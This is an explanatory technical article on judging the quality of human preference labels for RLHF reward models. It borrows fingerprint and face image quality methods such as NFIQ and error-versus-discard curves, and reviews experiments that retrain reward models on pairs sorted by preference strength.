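# Scoring human feedback labels by their predicted effect on downstream reward accuracy

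## How preference labels train a model, and three meanings of label quality

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. AI developers collect thousands of these labels because people can often recognise a good answer to a vague request more easily than they can write rules for one. The prompt, the two responses and the label form a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts which one people prefer. The reward model then guides the training of the policy, the model that answers users. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

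Preference labels are expensive, and some help much more than others. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. He expects much of the early batches to be thrown away, and thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never went into a final model. A developer who could pick out the useful labels would save money and might also get a better model. One way is to inspect the labels themselves, for instance by checking whether several annotators agree. Engineers of fingerprint and face recognition instead define an image's quality by how well it predicts the errors of the system that has to match the image. Whether preference labels can be scored this way depends first on what a label does during training.

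### From one judgement to a trained policy

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an early and detailed account of how Anthropic gathered preference labels. A crowdworker typed a request into a chat window, a language model produced two replies, and the worker chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strong each preference was, but Bai and colleagues used that mark only to drop the weakest preferences, and treated every remaining label as a plain choice of equal weight. Each training example therefore contains only a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$.

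A reward model usually starts out as a language model. The developer adds a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and a response into a single number, $r(x,y)$. Some rule then has to connect these numbers to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

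The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the average over all preference pairs of

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. The reward model gives 1.5 to a reply that recommends blotting and 0.5 to one that recommends scrubbing. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers blotting is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose blotting and 1.31 if the annotator chose scrubbing. The slope of the loss matters more than its value because the slope determines how strongly the pair affects the scores in the next training step. The slope with respect to the gap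 has size 0.27 if the annotator chose blotting and 0.73 if the annotator chose scrubbing. At a gap of 5, these sizes become 0.007 and 0.993. A label that contradicts what the reward model has already learned can therefore have more than a hundred times as strong an effect as one that agrees with it, whether the label is a valuable correction or a mistake.

Once the reward model is ready, the policy generates responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

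$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far their output probabilities have drifted apart. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without that penalty the policy could wander off to responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate. Nobody consults the labels at this stage, and a label can affect the policy only through the scores it helped to shape.

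Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the intermediate step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the policy that maximises the quantity above has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the loss becomes

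$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

A developer can minimise this on the preference pairs without training a separate reward model or using reinforcement learning, so each label directly affects the policy.

### Reward accuracy and policy behaviour

To measure reward accuracy, a developer sets aside some preference pairs before training and calculates how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. Public tests use the same method. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used one called RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, while the loss also depends on the size of the difference, so a label can shift many scores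 slightly without changing the accuracy.

Policy behaviour is what the policy does when someone uses it, including whether it helps, whether it invents facts and how often it refuses. Measuring it takes more work than measuring accuracy on held-out pairs, since a developer has to train the policy, collect its answers and have somebody judge them. Bai and colleagues, for example, had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and recorded whose reply they picked at each turn. The two measures can disagree because a policy in training produces responses that may look quite unlike the ones in the held-out pairs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) remark in *RewardBench 2* that progress in evaluating reward models has not brought matching gains in their downstream use.

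### The effect of removing one label

The most direct way to find out what a label contributes is to take it away and train again. Let $\theta$ be the parameters that come from training on all $n$ labels, and $\theta_{-i}$ the parameters that come from training on all of them except label $i$. With $L$ standing for the loss on a validation set of trusted held-out pairs, the leave-one-out effect of label $i$ is

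$$L(\theta_{-i}) - L(\theta).$$

A positive value means that removing the label raises the loss, so the label was helping. Reward accuracy or a measure of policy behaviour can replace $L$, with the sign reversed when higher values are better.

Removing a label changes the training set, and the exact effect is unknown until someone trains a model on what remains. Finding the exact effect of every label therefore takes one retraining per label, plus the original run. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, called this "prohibitively slow", though their models were far smaller than today's. The training set that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released in *HelpSteer2-Preference* has 6,766 pairs, which is small by the standards of the field, and would still need 6,767 runs.

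Even that would probably not be enough, because training is partly random. The order of the data and the initial values of new parameters vary from run to run, so *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats the output of a run as an average over possible runs plus a noise term. Removing one example among thousands usually changes the average by less than the noise. In an experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), with a small neural network and a public dataset about concrete, the outputs after removing different single examples were so noisy and so similar that predicted and measured effects hardly correlated. The averages over a very large number of runs did differ, and the prediction method tracked the differences. So the effects are real, but measuring them takes many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) measured leave-one-out effects for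 just 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a very small language model, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. The same design applied to all 6,766 pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference would take 338,350 runs.

For this reason nearly all practical work relies on estimates. An influence score, for example, approximates the leave-one-out effect from gradients, without any retraining.

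### Character, fidelity and utility

Biometrics has separate terms for three meanings of "quality". Grother and Tabassi (2006), in *Performance of Biometric Sample Quality Measures*, distinguish character, the properties of the source (such as scars on a finger); fidelity, how faithfully the sample represents the source (noise in a scan reduces it); and utility, the sample's predicted contribution to the system's performance. The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality* (2024), still uses these terms.

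For preference labels, character means the nature of the pair before anyone has judged it. Two responses may differ so plainly that almost everybody would choose the same one, or be so close that the choice is nearly arbitrary. Lambert reproduces a close pair that ChatGPT once offered him, in which the two answers had almost identical content. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators judged each pair. The retained judgements averaged out to no preference for 22% of pairs, which Wang and colleagues discarded. Some of those pairs may have had no clear winner even though the annotators were careful.

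Fidelity is the match between the recorded label and what the person prefers. Haste, misreading a response, and the order of presentation can all reduce it. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response read last may have made a stronger impression, though stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of labels. Such disagreement is limited evidence of infidelity, because two people who sincerely want different things can label faithfully and still disagree.

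A faithful label also doesn't have to favour a true or correct response. The person choosing only has to think that response is the better of the two. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, presumably because they had not clicked on them. Such a label can be faithful and still push the reward model towards made-up links. It may even raise the measured reward accuracy if the held-out labels come from the same workers.

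Utility is a label's effect on the trained model, measured as the leave-one-out effect on reward accuracy or on policy behaviour. Unlike fidelity, it depends on the model, the validation set and all the other labels in the training data, as well as on the label itself. Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez and Ortega-Garcia (2021), in *Quality Measures in Biometric Systems*, similarly point out that poor lighting can ruin a face image for one recognition algorithm and make no difference to another. A label's utility also depends on the other labels because they train the reward model together, whereas a biometric matcher is normally finished before it compares a given fingerprint.

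An invented example shows how much a label's fidelity and utility can differ. A user asks how long to boil an egg. One reply is "seven minutes", and the other is a refusal to give cooking advice. Suppose the training data already contain 200 similar pairs, each with a plain answer and a needless refusal, and annotators chose the answer in 180 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the reward model fits a single number for all these pairs, a bonus $b$ for answering. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when $\sigma(b)$ equals the share of labels that favour the answer, which is 0.9, so $b = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$.

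Now the egg pair joins the data as number 201. If the annotator prefers the answer and clicks on it, $b$ stays at 2.20 to two decimal places. If the annotator clicks on the refusal by accident, $b$ falls to 2.15. Either way, the reward model still scores answers above refusals in every held-out pair of this kind, so neither the faithful label nor the mistaken one changes reward accuracy.

The same misclick does much more harm when there are few labels. Suppose there are only three such pairs, with two labels for the answer and one for the refusal, which gives $b = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If a misclick had switched one of the two answer labels to the refusal, $b$ would be $-0.69$, and the reward model would rank every such pair the wrong way round. A check on fidelity alone would count this misclick and the earlier one as equally bad. Real reward models have billions of parameters, and similar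 pairs share only some of them, so nobody can calculate a label's utility by hand this way.

### The recurring datasets

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Research on label quality therefore relies on a few public datasets.

Anthropic's helpfulness data are the comparisons described above. US crowdworkers, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelance platform Upwork, labelled about 118,000 of them: 44,000 on replies from an early model, 52,000 on replies that a reward model had helped to select, and 22,000 on replies from models already trained with RLHF. Bai and colleagues vetted workers for writing quality but did not filter them by label quality.

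NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. About 1,000 annotators in the United States, recruited through Scale AI, rated responses one at a time for helpfulness and four other attributes, with at least three annotators per response. Researchers can derive preference pairs by comparing the two helpfulness ratings, but this loses information, because annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. HelpSteer2-Preference provides direct human choices between the same responses, with 7,118 pairs after filtering.

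*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) takes all its labels from GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI, rather than from people. The dataset has four responses to each of 63,967 instructions, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 scored each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and comparing the scores gives 340,025 pairs. Fidelity is harder to define here, because a label can match GPT-4's scores exactly and still go against what most people would choose.

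## Fingerprint and face quality defined by matching errors

Engineers used to judge the quality of a fingerprint image by eye, or with software whose results they then checked by eye. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial fingerprint systems for the government, and by 2004 its tests under the Patriot Act had shown that every system's performance varied widely, partly because of image quality. NIST also held about 68 million fingerprints from 16 million people, too many to grade by hand. *Fingerprint Image Quality* (Tabassi, Wilson and Watson, 2004) proposed defining an image's quality as a prediction, made before a matcher runs, of how well the matcher will perform on that image. This definition needs no human grader.

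A matcher gives two images a similarity score, and the system declares a match if the score is above a threshold. A false non-match occurs when two images of the same finger score too low. A false match occurs when images of different fingers score above the threshold.

### The normalised match score and NFIQ

To train software that predicts performance, Tabassi and colleagues first had to express the performance of a single image as a number. The raw similarity score would not do, because every matcher has its own scale. NIST set the threshold at 350 for one commercial system and at 0.24 for another. So they compared each image $i$ with a second image of the same finger, which gave a score $s_{ii}$, and also with images from many other people, which gave scores with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The normalised match score is

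$$o_i = \frac{s_{ii} - m_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Suppose a clear print scores 120 against its partner and an average of 20 against strangers' prints, with a standard deviation of 8. Its normalised match score is 12.5, and a stranger's print is very unlikely to score nearly as high as the partner. If a smudged print scores only 44 against its partner, with the same average and standard deviation against strangers' prints, its normalised match score is 3. In a database of thousands of strangers, a few may well score higher than the partner.

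Calculating this number requires a second image, which does not exist when a traveller first scans a finger, so the NIST Fingerprint Image Quality score (NFIQ) predicts it from the first image alone. The software extracts 11 features, including the area of the print, the share of that area at each of four levels of clarity, and the number of minutiae, which are points where a ridge ends or splits. A higher count of minutiae does not always mean a better print. The software found 57 in one clear print and rated 34 of them reliable, but found 182 in one poor print and rated none reliable.

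No single feature had a rank correlation above 0.39 with the normalised match score, and no linear regression explained more than 30% of its variation. Tabassi and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to sort images into five levels instead of predicting the exact score. Level 1 ("excellent") covers the top 40% of normalised match scores among correctly matched images. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are "very good", "good" and "fair". Level 5 ("poor") covers the lowest scores, where every image in the training data had failed to match.

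A low match score does not show which of the two images was poor. The NIST team first gave both images the same quality level and trained the network on them. They then used the network's predictions to pick the better image of each pair and trained again without it. To avoid training a network that learned only one matcher's weaknesses, they kept only images that three matchers (two commercial and one of NIST's own) had put in the same level. This probably made NFIQ more general, but it also left out the images on which matchers differ most.

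One test used right index fingers from 6,000 people at US points of entry, none of whom had been in the training data. With one commercial matcher at a fixed threshold, the false non-match rate was 0.3% at level 1, 0.6% at level 2, 0.7% at level 3, 5.0% at level 4 and 7.4% at level 5. Levels 4 and 5 made up 4% of the set and, by these rates, accounted for roughly 30% of the false non-matches. Prints at these two levels were much more likely to fail to match, but most of the failures still involved prints that NFIQ had rated good or better. Tabassi and Wilson (2005) reported in *A Novel Approach to Fingerprint Image Quality* that the score predicted performance in all 280 combinations of matcher and dataset they tried.

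NIST began work on a successor in 2011 with two German federal agencies and several research groups. *NFIQ 2* (Tabassi, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) describes a score from 0 to 100, computed by a random forest of 100 decision trees. The forest was trained on 6,629 images of either very high or very low utility. The high-utility images had NFIQ level 1 and very high same-finger scores from every matcher in the project. The low-utility images had NFIQ level 5 and same-finger scores below the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

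The NFIQ 2 score is the forest's estimate of the probability that a new image belongs with the high-utility images, multiplied by 100. A score of 50 means that the forest rates the image as equally likely to belong with the high-utility or low-utility images, not that half of its comparisons will fail. Because the original NFIQ was used to help choose the training images, NFIQ 2 may miss some of the same quality problems. NIST now distributes version 2.3, which corresponds to the 2024 edition of the international standard for fingerprint quality.

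### A test for any quality score

NFIQ is one of many quality scores, and vendors keep the workings of some of the others secret. *Performance of Biometric Quality Measures* (Grother and Tabassi, 2007) explains how to test any of them, for fingerprints, faces or any other biometric. It treats the quality algorithm as a black box that takes one sample and returns one number, so the evaluator does not need to know how the algorithm works. The number has to predict matching performance, "whether by design or correlation".

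Tabassi and Grother (2008), in *Biometric Quality*, explain why the prediction can never be exact. If a matcher compares two samples $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the same person, one can write its similarity score as

$$s = P\big(Q(d_1),\, Q(d_2)\big) + \varepsilon,$$

where $Q$ is the quality algorithm, $P$ is some rule that predicts the similarity score from the two quality scores, and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the prediction. If $Q$ could examine both samples together, it could simply imitate the matcher. But it has to work on one sample at a time, because often only one exists, and it has to reduce that sample to a single number. So Tabassi and Grother do not ask quality scores to predict similarity scores precisely. They ask only that better quality should go with higher similarity scores.

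They also reject human opinion as the standard. A face image may look sharp to a person while a particular matcher does better with a slightly blurred one. In that case, they consider the person's rating wrong. A human inspector can predict a matcher's errors only as far as human vision resembles the matcher. In one example, three leading commercial matchers correctly matched two visibly poor prints of the same finger, both at NFIQ level 5. The prints came from a single session, which tends to produce unrealistically high similarity scores, so the example also shows that one successful match proves little about an image.

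### Building a discard curve

In practice, an officer who sees a low quality score can ask the traveller to try again. A discard curve estimates how much accuracy improves when the worst images never reach the matcher. The evaluator collects pairs of samples that come from the same person, runs the matcher on each pair and fixes a threshold $t$. Every pair with a similarity score at or below $t$ counts as an error. The evaluator then gives each pair $j$ a quality $q_j$, which is the lower of its two samples' quality scores, since one bad image is enough to spoil a comparison. The false non-match rate among pairs with a quality of at least $u$ is

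$$\text{FNMR}(t,u) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } s_j \le t \text{ and } q_j \ge u}{\text{number of pairs with } q_j \ge u}.$$

Raising $u$ discards more of the lowest-scoring pairs. The curve plots the error rate of the remaining pairs against the fraction discarded, with the matcher and its threshold held fixed.

Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 same-person comparisons and 50 of them fail, so the starting error rate is 5%. Discarding the worst-scored 5% removes 50 comparisons, and the new error rate depends on how many of the 50 failures are among them.

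A perfect quality score ranks all 50 failures lowest, so the 950 remaining comparisons contain no errors. A random score removes 2.5 failures on average, leaving 47.5 errors in 950 comparisons, and the error rate stays at 5%. If a good but imperfect score removes 20 failures and 30 successful comparisons, the error rate falls to 3.2% (30 of 950). If a score removes 50 successful comparisons and no failures, the rate rises to 5.3%.

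The table continues the example. The numbers for the good score are invented, but the error rate falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as it often does with real scores.

| Share discarded | Comparisons left | Errors left, good score | Error rate, good score | Error rate, random score | Error rate, perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 950 | 30 | 3.2% | 5.0% | 0% |
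| 10% | 900 | 22 | 2.4% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 15% | 850 | 18 | 2.1% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 20% | 800 | 15 | 1.9% | 5.0% | 0% |

Real quality scores are a long way from perfect. Tabassi and Grother plotted discard curves for three fingerprint quality algorithms and found that even after they discarded 20% of the comparisons, the false non-match rate had fallen only by about half. NFIQ achieved that improvement after just 5%. In an operational dataset, removing the worst 1.65% of fingerprints cut one commercial matcher's equal error rate from 0.47% to 0.24%. (The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.)

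How well a quality algorithm appears to work also depends on the test images. Tabassi and Grother ran a face quality algorithm on photographs at full, half and quarter size. The curve for all the sizes together was lower than the curve for any one size. A mixed collection contains some images that are obviously worse than others, which the algorithm can easily pick out. When all the images are about equally good, the differences it has to detect are much smaller.

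### Reference lines and the area under the curve

Evaluators usually compare several quality algorithms, and their curves often cross. Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms*, describe two reference lines that help in reading them. If the starting error is $e$ and the fraction discarded is $d$, the theoretical best line is

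$$\max(0,\; e - d).$$

In the example, this reference line starts at 5% and reaches zero when 5% of the comparisons are gone. Even a perfect score's curve stays slightly above the line on the way down, because the number of remaining comparisons also shrinks. With a perfect score, the error rate after removing 25 failures is 25 out of 975, or 2.56%, while the line is at 2.5%. The other reference line is flat at the starting error, which is the average for many random scores. An algorithm whose curve is clearly above the flat line does worse than chance.

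To turn a curve into one number, evaluators calculate the partial area under it, from zero up to a chosen discard limit. A smaller area is better. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives the good score an area of about 0.0056 up to a limit of 20%. The random score has an area of $0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01$. Evaluators can then subtract the area under the theoretical best line, $0.05^2/2 = 0.00125$, because no algorithm could avoid it. This leaves about 0.0043 for the good score and 0.00875 for the random score, which puts the good score about halfway between random and perfect. For real data, Schlett and colleagues recommend drawing the curve in steps instead of straight lines, because the error rate changes only when a comparison is discarded.

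The limit excludes discard rates close to 100%, where so few comparisons remain that a handful of failures can raise the error rate steeply. Performance beyond the limit also hardly matters in practice, because a border agency that had to reject a fifth of its images would already have a failing system.

### How the ranking depends on the test

Because the area is a single number, it can be used to rank algorithms. Schlett and colleagues compared five face quality algorithms using one face matcher, ArcFace, and two public datasets. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) contains web photographs of ordinary size and gave 242,257 same-person comparisons. TinyFace contains faces only about 30 pixels across and gave 19,478. With a starting error of 5% and a discard limit of 20%, as in the worked example, MagFace ranked first on LFW with an area of 0.0036, followed closely by CR-FIQA(L) with 0.0038.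 SER-FIQ ranked last with 0.0067.

On TinyFace, CR-FIQA(L) had the smallest area, 0.00588, and SER-FIQ was almost equal at 0.00589. SER-FIQ was the worst of the five algorithms on LFW, even though the matcher, starting error and discard limit were the same. All of these areas are below the 0.00875 of a random score, so even SER-FIQ's scores on LFW were useful.

Schlett and colleagues then ranked the algorithms under 200 settings for each dataset, with starting errors from 1% to 10% and discard limits from 1% to 20%. MagFace was at or very near the top in every LFW ranking, but on TinyFace an algorithm called PCNet came first under at least one setting and last under another. Someone promoting a particular algorithm could often find a setting that ranked it highly.

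The rankings varied most when the discard limit was low. Nobody knows the correct ranking for real images, so Schlett and colleagues also simulated 250,000 samples with known true utility. They made five artificial quality scores by adding different amounts of noise to the true values, so the score with the least noise should have ranked first. In one version of the simulation, even that score ranked last under some settings. At higher discard limits, the rankings were close to the correct order regardless of the starting error. Schlett and colleagues therefore recommend the highest limit that still makes sense in operation.

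Their tests used a single face matcher, but a quality score can work better for one matcher than for another. In NIST's 2004 test at US points of entry, the commercial matcher described above failed on 7.4% of same-finger comparisons at NFIQ level 5, the poorest quality. Tabassi and colleagues found that another matcher's failure rate on the same fingers rose from 1.2% at level 1 to 38% at level 5. The levels ranked in the same order for both matchers, but the failure rate at level 5 was about five times as high for the second.

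As quality fell, false matches became more common with five of the matchers, less common with four others, and showed no pattern with several more. NFIQ therefore predicted false non-matches much better than false matches.

Grother and Tabassi concluded in their 2006 talk that "Matcher dependence is OK", and that quality scores probably work better when they reflect the weaknesses of a particular matcher. A score meant for every matcher can only rank images, because some matchers are better than others. Tabassi's *Overview of biometric quality* (2009) still listed matcher dependence as an open challenge, but it also showed that a rough ranking can be useful. In her example, sending only the images at NFIQ levels 4 and 5 to a more accurate matcher cut the false non-match rate from 1.36% to 0.78%, at a fixed false match rate of 0.1%.

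The discard curve has become the usual test. In 2023 Schlett and colleagues called it the de facto standard and reported that the next edition of ISO/IEC 29794-1, the general standard on biometric sample quality, was standardising it as the "error versus discard characteristic". That edition appeared in 2024.

### Replacing the matcher with a person

One recent study is closer to preference labelling because its errors depend on a person's judgement. *A Quantitative Method for Shoulder Presentation Evaluation in Biometric Identity Documents* (Ridao, 2025) presents a score for whether the person in a passport photograph has both shoulders square to the camera. Ridao had no matcher errors to test the score against, so he rated 121 photographs himself. He counted an error whenever he had rated a photograph as acceptable (at least 0.8 out of 1) but the algorithm had scored it lower than 0.8.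 The starting error was 19.5%, or 16 of the 82 photographs he found acceptable. After he discarded the lowest-scored 20% of all photographs, the error was still 17.5%.

The curve is hard to interpret, so this result may not be as weak as it looks. An error rate of 17.5% means that only two of the 24 discarded photographs were acceptable. Ridao had also judged the other 22 to be badly posed, but discarding them could not lower an error rate that counts only acceptable photographs.

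The far end of the curve is no more informative. Every error is by definition a photograph with a score below 0.8, and 50 of the 121 photographs score below 0.8. Discarding the lowest 41% therefore removes every error, even if the score is a poor measure of quality. In an ordinary discard curve, the errors come from a matcher that doesn't use the quality score, but here the score helps define them. Ridao acknowledges that the test needs more raters and a real face matcher.

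### Three differences between samples and labels

Two fingerprints either come from the same finger or they do not, so a matcher that rejects a genuine pair has made an error whatever anyone thinks of the images. Identity records can be wrong, but a correct answer still exists and somebody may find it. Preferences have no independent correct answer, since two careful annotators can disagree without either being wrong. Reward accuracy therefore always means agreement with particular people, and a developer can raise it without improving the reward model by dropping disputed pairs from the held-out set. Readers of a claim about label quality need to know whose labels are in the validation set and whether the quality score was used in selecting them.

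A biometric sample is an input to a fixed matcher, while a preference label changes the model being measured. In the worked example, the evaluator ran the matcher once on 1,000 comparisons and then only had to sort and count the results. For preference labels, each point on the discard curve needs a new reward model, trained on the remaining labels and tested on the same held-out pairs.

The two reference lines do not carry over either. In biometrics the errors are among the comparisons being discarded, so discarding 5% of comparisons can remove at most 5 percentage points of error. Discarding 5% of the training labels might lower the error on held-out pairs by more than that, or raise it. Random discarding need not give a flat line, because training on less data may well make the reward model worse. A fair test of a label score has to compare it with random discarding of the same number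 of labels. A score calculated with one reward model may not hold for another, much as NFIQ levels meant different things for different matchers.

Labels also interact during training, whereas a smudged fingerprint affects only the comparisons that include it. Suppose that only two labels in a training set favour a correct medicine dose over a confident but wrong one, and that either label is enough for the reward model to learn the difference. Removing one leaves reward accuracy unchanged, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. A developer who discards all low-scoring labels could remove both, and the reward model would then get such questions wrong. Two misleading labels can likewise each have an effect of zero if either is enough to cause the same harm. Even exact leave-one-out effects may therefore fail to predict the effect of removing a batch of labels, which is what a discard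 curve measures.

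## Reward models retrained on preference pairs sorted by strength

A developer can draw a discard curve for preference data in two ways. A test-side curve removes low-scoring held-out pairs and keeps the reward model fixed, just as evaluators of fingerprint quality remove poor images without changing the matcher. A training-side curve removes low-scoring pairs from the training data and retrains the reward model for each point, so it is the only one of the two that measures what the labels contribute to the model.

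A curve of held-out accuracy as low-scoring pairs are discarded can still show on which comparisons the reward model is reliable, but it is easy to choose a score that makes the curve rise automatically. Suppose a reward model ranks 700 of 1,000 held-out pairs correctly, and the developer scores each pair by the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's. All 300 errors have negative scores, because in each one the model gave the rejected response the higher reward. Discarding the lowest-scoring 30% therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 100% without any change in the model. The absolute difference between the two rewards is a safer score because it does not depend on which response the annotator chose.

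### Why the control has to be the same size

Removing the lowest-scored fifth of the training pairs changes both which pairs remain and how many, and removing a random fifth helps separate the two effects. Suppose a reward model reaches 70.0% accuracy when trained on every pair and 70.3% when trained without the lowest-scored fifth. If removing a random fifth lowers accuracy to 69.2%, choosing which pairs to remove was worth 1.1 points, and the loss of data offset 0.8 of them. If removing a random fifth also gives 70.3%, the quality score contributed nothing. The developer should repeat the random removal several times, since a difference of a few tenths of a point can easily come from the randomness of training.

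The effect of dataset size on reward model accuracy varies a good deal. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on samples of different sizes from four public datasets. With SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by an average of 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. The other three datasets gave smaller gains. On the public test RewardBench, extra data often did not help and sometimes lowered scores, and training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 pairs from Anthropic's data. A developer could discard pairs by almost any rule and see no loss on a test like RewardBench.

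### Ten reward models and ten groups of pairs

An early training-side experiment appeared in January 2024. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used about 170,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, which cover harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and held out a tenth of them for validation. They trained ten reward models on the remaining pairs, each time in a different random order, starting from Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The preference strength of pair $i$ is the average gap between the two rewards:

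$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\Big(r_m(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r_m(x_i,y_{r,i})\Big).$$

A positive strength means that the ten models, on average, score the annotator's preferred reply higher than the other. In one pair, with a strength of 9.16, a user asks for a singer's home address, and the annotator preferred a refusal to a reply that gave one. In another, with a strength of 0.0027, a user wants help with a running routine, and the two replies ask almost the same clarifying question. A pair about how to study for a test has a strength of −5.86, and Wang and colleagues class its label as incorrect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that strength gives the annotator's choice a probability of about 0.3%.

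About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength, even though the models had trained on those labels. Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by strength, split them into ten equal groups of roughly 15,000 and trained a new reward model from scratch on each group. Models trained on either of the two weakest groups did worse than random guessing on the validation set, and models trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. The remaining six groups each produced a useful reward model, but the model trained on the strongest group was not the best. Its training loss fell quickly to zero, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning surface patterns that separate very different responses.

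All ten groups are the same size, so the number of pairs cannot explain the differences in their results. Training on a random tenth of the pairs would have provided a baseline for judging which groups are better than an ordinary sample. Even with that baseline, training on one group alone would not show the effect of removing it, because labels that do great damage on their own can do almost none when mixed with many better ones.

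Wang and colleagues came closer to a discard curve when they trained on growing subsets. Starting with the strongest pairs and adding weaker ones gives a discard curve for the training data, in reverse. Validation accuracy did not decline during training as long as the subset contained no mislabelled pairs. When they started with the weakest pairs instead, the reward model needed a large amount of good data to recover.

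They also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the two weakest groups and retrained on each group. Accuracy rose well above its earlier level. Most of this rise follows from the loss function, so it adds little separate evidence that the original labels were wrong. The loss depends only on $r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$, so swapping every pair in a group has the same effect as reversing the sign of the reward. A group that gives 40% accuracy should therefore give about 60% after the swap, apart from the randomness of training. The experiment confirms that these pairs contain information, since a group with purely random labels would stay at 50% either way.

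A harder test is to flip the suspect labels inside the full training set. The result depended on who had labelled the validation pairs. On the original validation labels, the ordinary reward model reached a higher accuracy than the models trained on corrected labels, but its accuracy peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then declined. The models trained on corrected labels were more stable and did better overall on validation pairs relabelled by GPT-4, and on pairs where GPT-4 and the original annotators agreed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model had overfitted to noise in the annotators' labels. If those annotators are the standard, though, the correction could equally have removed some of their real preferences.

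### Can the ensemble judge its own labels?

The ten models learned from the labels they are supposed to check, but for random mistakes this matters less than it might seem. Training pushes each model to agree with every label, so if a pair's strength is still below zero, the other labels outweighed its own. If anything, the ensemble will miss some mistakes because it has learned them.

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose 200 pairs each contain a long, confident, wrong answer and a short, correct one, and annotators chose the long answer in 150 of them. All ten models will probably learn to favour the long answer, and the 50 correct labels will have negative strength. Flipping those 50 would make all 200 labels wrong. Using ten models instead of one doesn't help, because they all train on the same 150 mistakes, only in a different order.

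Wang and colleagues checked the score on the validation pairs, which the ensemble had not trained on. They sorted these pairs by strength, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label in 95.6% of the strongest 500 pairs, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero and 16.4% of the weakest 500. So the score helps predict whether GPT-4 will agree with a label, even on new pairs.

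However, the weakest 500 pairs are only about 3% of the validation set, so the 16.4% figure doesn't describe the whole weakest fifth, where many pairs have strengths only slightly below zero. GPT-4 may also share some of the ensemble's biases, such as a bias toward long answers, in which case the two would agree on the same mistakes. A check by people who take the time to verify the answers would be more convincing.

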